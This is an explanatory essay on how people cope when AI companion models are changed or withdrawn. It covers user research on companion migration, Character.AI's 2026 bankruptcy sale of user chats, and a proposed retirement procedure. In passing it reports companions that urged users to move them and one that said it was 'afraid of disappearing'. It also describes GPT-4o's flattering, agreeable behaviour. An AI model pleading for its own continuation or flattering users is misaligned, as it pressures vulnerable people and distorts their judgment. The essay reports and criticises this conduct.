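Character.AI gave under-18s nearly four weeks' notice before it ended their open-ended chat in November 2025, citing unanswered questions about long-term use. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its approach "more conservative than our peers". It is much less clear how teenagers took the loss than how adults took theirs. The posts Blake and colleagues studied end eight months before the ban, and a teenager who mourned a character in private would have left little evidence for researchers to find.

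### How people explain a changed companion

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people whose companions run on general assistants, mainly ChatGPT. In late 2025 the researchers collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with over 75,000 members. They also surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13, 11 of them women. The survey received 502 responses, but the researchers rejected most as spam or too poor to use.

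Participants generally blamed the company for a change, not the companion. They said OpenAI had "lobotomized" or "censored" their companions, or refused to let them speak. On this view, the real Leo still exists behind the new rules. The software contains no hidden Leo, but the idea lets people stay loyal to the companion while resenting the company, and gives them a reason to try to get him back.

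Other explanations were more technical. Participants who knew more about the software tended to describe a companion as patterns of behaviour that reflect the model's training data. Someone in love with such a pattern can still miss it, and one participant pointed out that a human could be described in the same way. Another excused odd behaviour as glitches, "because he's a digital entity". A few people preferred the new model, including one who was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

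About a third of the Reddit discussion concerned model changes or ways of coping with them. The discussion also became gradually less positive after GPT-5 came out. Software scored how positive each text was, and the daily average rose by 0.00017 a day before the release and fell by 0.00033 a day afterwards. There was little immediate drop, and 100 days of decline at that rate would lower the average by only 0.033.

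The update may not explain the whole decline. Lee and colleagues had no comparison community, so they can't separate the update's effect from the effects of anything else that happened that autumn. They also started from the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, so the older posts in the collection are more likely to be popular. If popular posts are more cheerful, the tone would appear to fall over time even if nobody's mood had changed. They added other posts by the same users, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

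### Rebuilding a companion or moving it

Most of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed tried to recover the companion they knew. They kept "memory documents" about the relationship, often in Google Docs or a note-taking app, and shortened them when they grew too long. Several repeated particular phrases after an update to bring back the companion's old manner. Repeating phrases could work for the same reason sample dialogue does, but the study didn't test it.

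Others moved the companion from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer, usually by copying over the instructions and memory documents. The results were close to the original but not identical. One participant's companion said all the same things on Grok, "maybe a little less poetic". Another accepted that his would be a little different. People also found that each model had its own personality. They described Claude as nice but less spontaneous than GPT-4o, and some disliked Grok's "frat-boy" manner.

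Some companions urged their users to make the move, and one said it was "afraid of disappearing". A model will readily produce such a line when it is continuing a love story in which the couple may be separated. It still puts pressure on the user that few people would find easy to ignore.

Lee and colleagues conclude that these disruptions rarely ended relationships. But they recruited mostly from communities for people with AI companions, and someone who gave up after an update had less reason to stay in them. Ayrin, who lost interest in Leo after updates, might not have answered the survey.

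A user who wants to move a character can take only some of its parts.

| Part | Can the user take it? | What it does on another platform |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, greeting and sample dialogue | Yes, if the user wrote them or can see them | Sets up the same person and way of speaking |
| Chat log | Often, by downloading or copying it | Supplies facts and examples, but is usually too long to use whole |
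| Memory file | Only if the platform shows it | Preserves the main facts of the relationship |
| Hidden instructions and filters | No | The new company applies its own |
| The model's manner | No | The new model has its own |

A new model can process only a small part of the chat log at once, even though the log looks like the most valuable part. If Sam and Nora exchange 40 messages of 150 tokens a day, a year's log is 2.19 million tokens. The largest window in the earlier example, with 62,000 tokens free for conversation, would hold less than 3% of that. Sam would do better to choose 20 exchanges in which Nora sounds most like herself, about 6,000 tokens, and add a page of facts.

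Platforms could make this easier by exporting the definition as a standard character card and the log and memories as plain text. European data protection law already gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided in a machine-readable form. Sam's messages fit that description better than Nora's replies, but he would have little use for half a conversation, so a platform should export both sides.

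An export can include the model's manner only if the company also releases the model. People with suitable computers could then run the old Nora indefinitely, but the company could no longer repair the model's faults or withdraw it.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Everyone with a character on Character.AI faced losing the whole service when the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a US business keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it hoped to sell the platform as a working service and would wind it down if no suitable bid came.

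The sale followed a common procedure in which an opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, makes a first offer and an auction then tests whether anyone will pay more. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces the court-approved notice, names Disney as the opening bidder for some of the assets. The company sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims as far as the law allows, which makes them more attractive because the buyer takes on fewer of the old company's liabilities.

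On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the consumer platform. The bidder offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on certain liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the agreement neither required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections nor limited what it could do with the data. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

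In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given users it flagged. The buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data. Yet the company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and attach conditions to any sale.

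The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought it allowed the sale of at least some chats. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) also quotes the office's filing on a chatbot that described itself as "a safe, confidential space" and promised not to share anything without permission. The model had no control over what the company did with its servers, but users could hardly be expected to check its promise against a legal document.

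At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy. Nguyen (2026) adds in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the review covers AI-related assets as well as accounts and chats, which matters because Character.AI has used people's conversations to train its models.

Deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale of the models until it knows how the company built them. He points to two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models they had developed with improperly obtained data, one involving a weight-loss service for children and the other a photo app. Destroying the models would stop a buyer from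 profiting from children's confessions, but the characters that depend on them would no longer behave as they did, including those written by adults who did nothing wrong. A court could lessen the disruption by allowing time to train a replacement.

### What the company promised its users

At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. Its licence doesn't include the app or users' chat histories. The judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

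In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chats. It promised that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs, and the buyer committed to high standards of safety and privacy.

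For an adult who loves a character, transferring it to a new company is much better than shutting it down. But it is hard to transfer the character without the user's data, because it would no longer feel familiar without their past conversations. Users who care more about privacy than about the character should still have a choice. Before the sale closes, the company could ask all users whether to move or delete their accounts. If someone doesn't answer, the company could hold back their account until they next log in.

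The promise about minors has gaps. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult is recorded as an adult, so their chats may move with the rest. Someone who is now 18 may have many conversations from when they were 14, and a rule about under-18 users could miss these too. The attorneys general had asked the court to protect chats that users created as minors, which is a better test. Teenagers whose accounts stay behind may also lose the old conversations they could still read after the 2025 ban. The company did not say in its announcement whether they could download them first.

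A commitment to high standards needs a means of enforcement. The judge could write specific limits into the order approving the sale, such as a ban on reselling chats and a duty to honour deletion requests. The new owner will be under financial pressure to break any softer promise. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the cash part of the winning bid would cover about three months of losses. The new owner will probably have to cut costs or earn more, and switching to a cheaper model would change every character on the site.

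### A procedure for change

Companies can't run every old model forever, but they can give people time to prepare. The following invented timetable is for a company that wants to save money by replacing the model behind Nora.

1. Sixty days ahead, the company tells users what will change, when and why. It does this in a notice outside the story and avoids announcing that Nora has "improved".
2. For those sixty days, users can switch between the old and new models with the same card and memories. New users get only the new one.
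3. The company offers a download of the definition, the whole conversation and the memory file, and keeps it available for 90 days after the change.
4. In the last two weeks, users can choose a farewell scene, skip it or write their own. The hidden instructions forbid Nora to beg, blame Sam or suggest that he could save her by paying.
5. The notice includes a way to reach a trained person and links to crisis services. These stay in place for at least a month after the old model goes.
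6. After 90 days the company deletes the data of people who have left, unless they ask it to do so sooner. It confirms the deletion and explains whether it used their chats to train a model.

Advance notice can itself upset people. The sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured rose most just before people lost the model, so a year's notice might leave people dreading the loss for all that time. But Sam can't save his conversations or get used to the new Nora if he learns of the change on the day it happens. Sixty days is a guess at a reasonable balance, and a company could test different periods. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before its final withdrawal of GPT-4o.

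Overlap is the most expensive step because the company has to run two models, but it lets users find out whether the new model is really worse, which a notice can't do. Sam could rewrite Nora's sample dialogue while the old version is still there to compare. When a service is shutting down, there is no new model to try, so the company should focus on export and make it available as early as possible.

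The farewell should be optional, since more than half of Kirk and colleagues' participants chose to leave without one. The ban on pleading matters more than usual here, because the company would profit if users paid for more time.

Users who lose a character need support from people as well as a list of telephone numbers. Someone upset about losing Nora can't easily turn to her for help, as they normally would in a crisis. Online communities already help, and moderators of companion forums often notice distress before the company does, so it makes sense to warn them in advance.

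Deleting everything on the last day would protect privacy but leave anyone who was too upset to press the download button without a copy. The 90-day delay gives them another chance. People who want their words deleted at once can still ask for that.

### When the old model is unsafe

Withdrawing a model slowly can be dangerous if it flatters people, feeds their delusions or encourages self-harm, because the people who depend on it are most at risk and will keep using it until it is withdrawn. OpenAI had described GPT-4o's behaviour as "overly flattering or agreeable", and in August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with the model. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If the parents are right, each month of overlap between the old and new models to spare some users' feelings could have done others much greater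 harm.

One reply is that sudden withdrawal can also do serious harm, as the suicide warnings in the Replika forum suggest. As an invented example, suppose that withdrawing an unsafe model overnight would seriously harm 24 people. Withdrawing it with two months' notice would harm 12, and the model itself would harm another 10 during those months. Notice would then be slightly better, harming 22 people in total instead of 24. If the model were twice as dangerous, notice would harm 32, and the company should switch it off at once. Nobody has measured the real numbers, so companies can't be sure which choice does less harm.

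Lee and colleagues suggest that restrictions may fail because determined users find ways to continue the relationship. Some of their participants moved to services that they liked for having fewer safeguards. This is a reason to make the replacement good enough that people want to stay. It is a weak reason to keep a dangerous model, since a company could use the same argument to excuse almost any product, and the study can't show how many people stopped instead of switching.

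The company can often block the dangerous behaviour immediately, for example by checking replies about self-harm, and keep the rest of the character while users prepare. This won't work for a fault such as flattery, which affects nearly everything the model writes. In that case the company should shorten the overlap to days, or end it, and keep the other steps. Sam can still download his conversations, read an honest explanation and talk to a person after the old Nora has gone.
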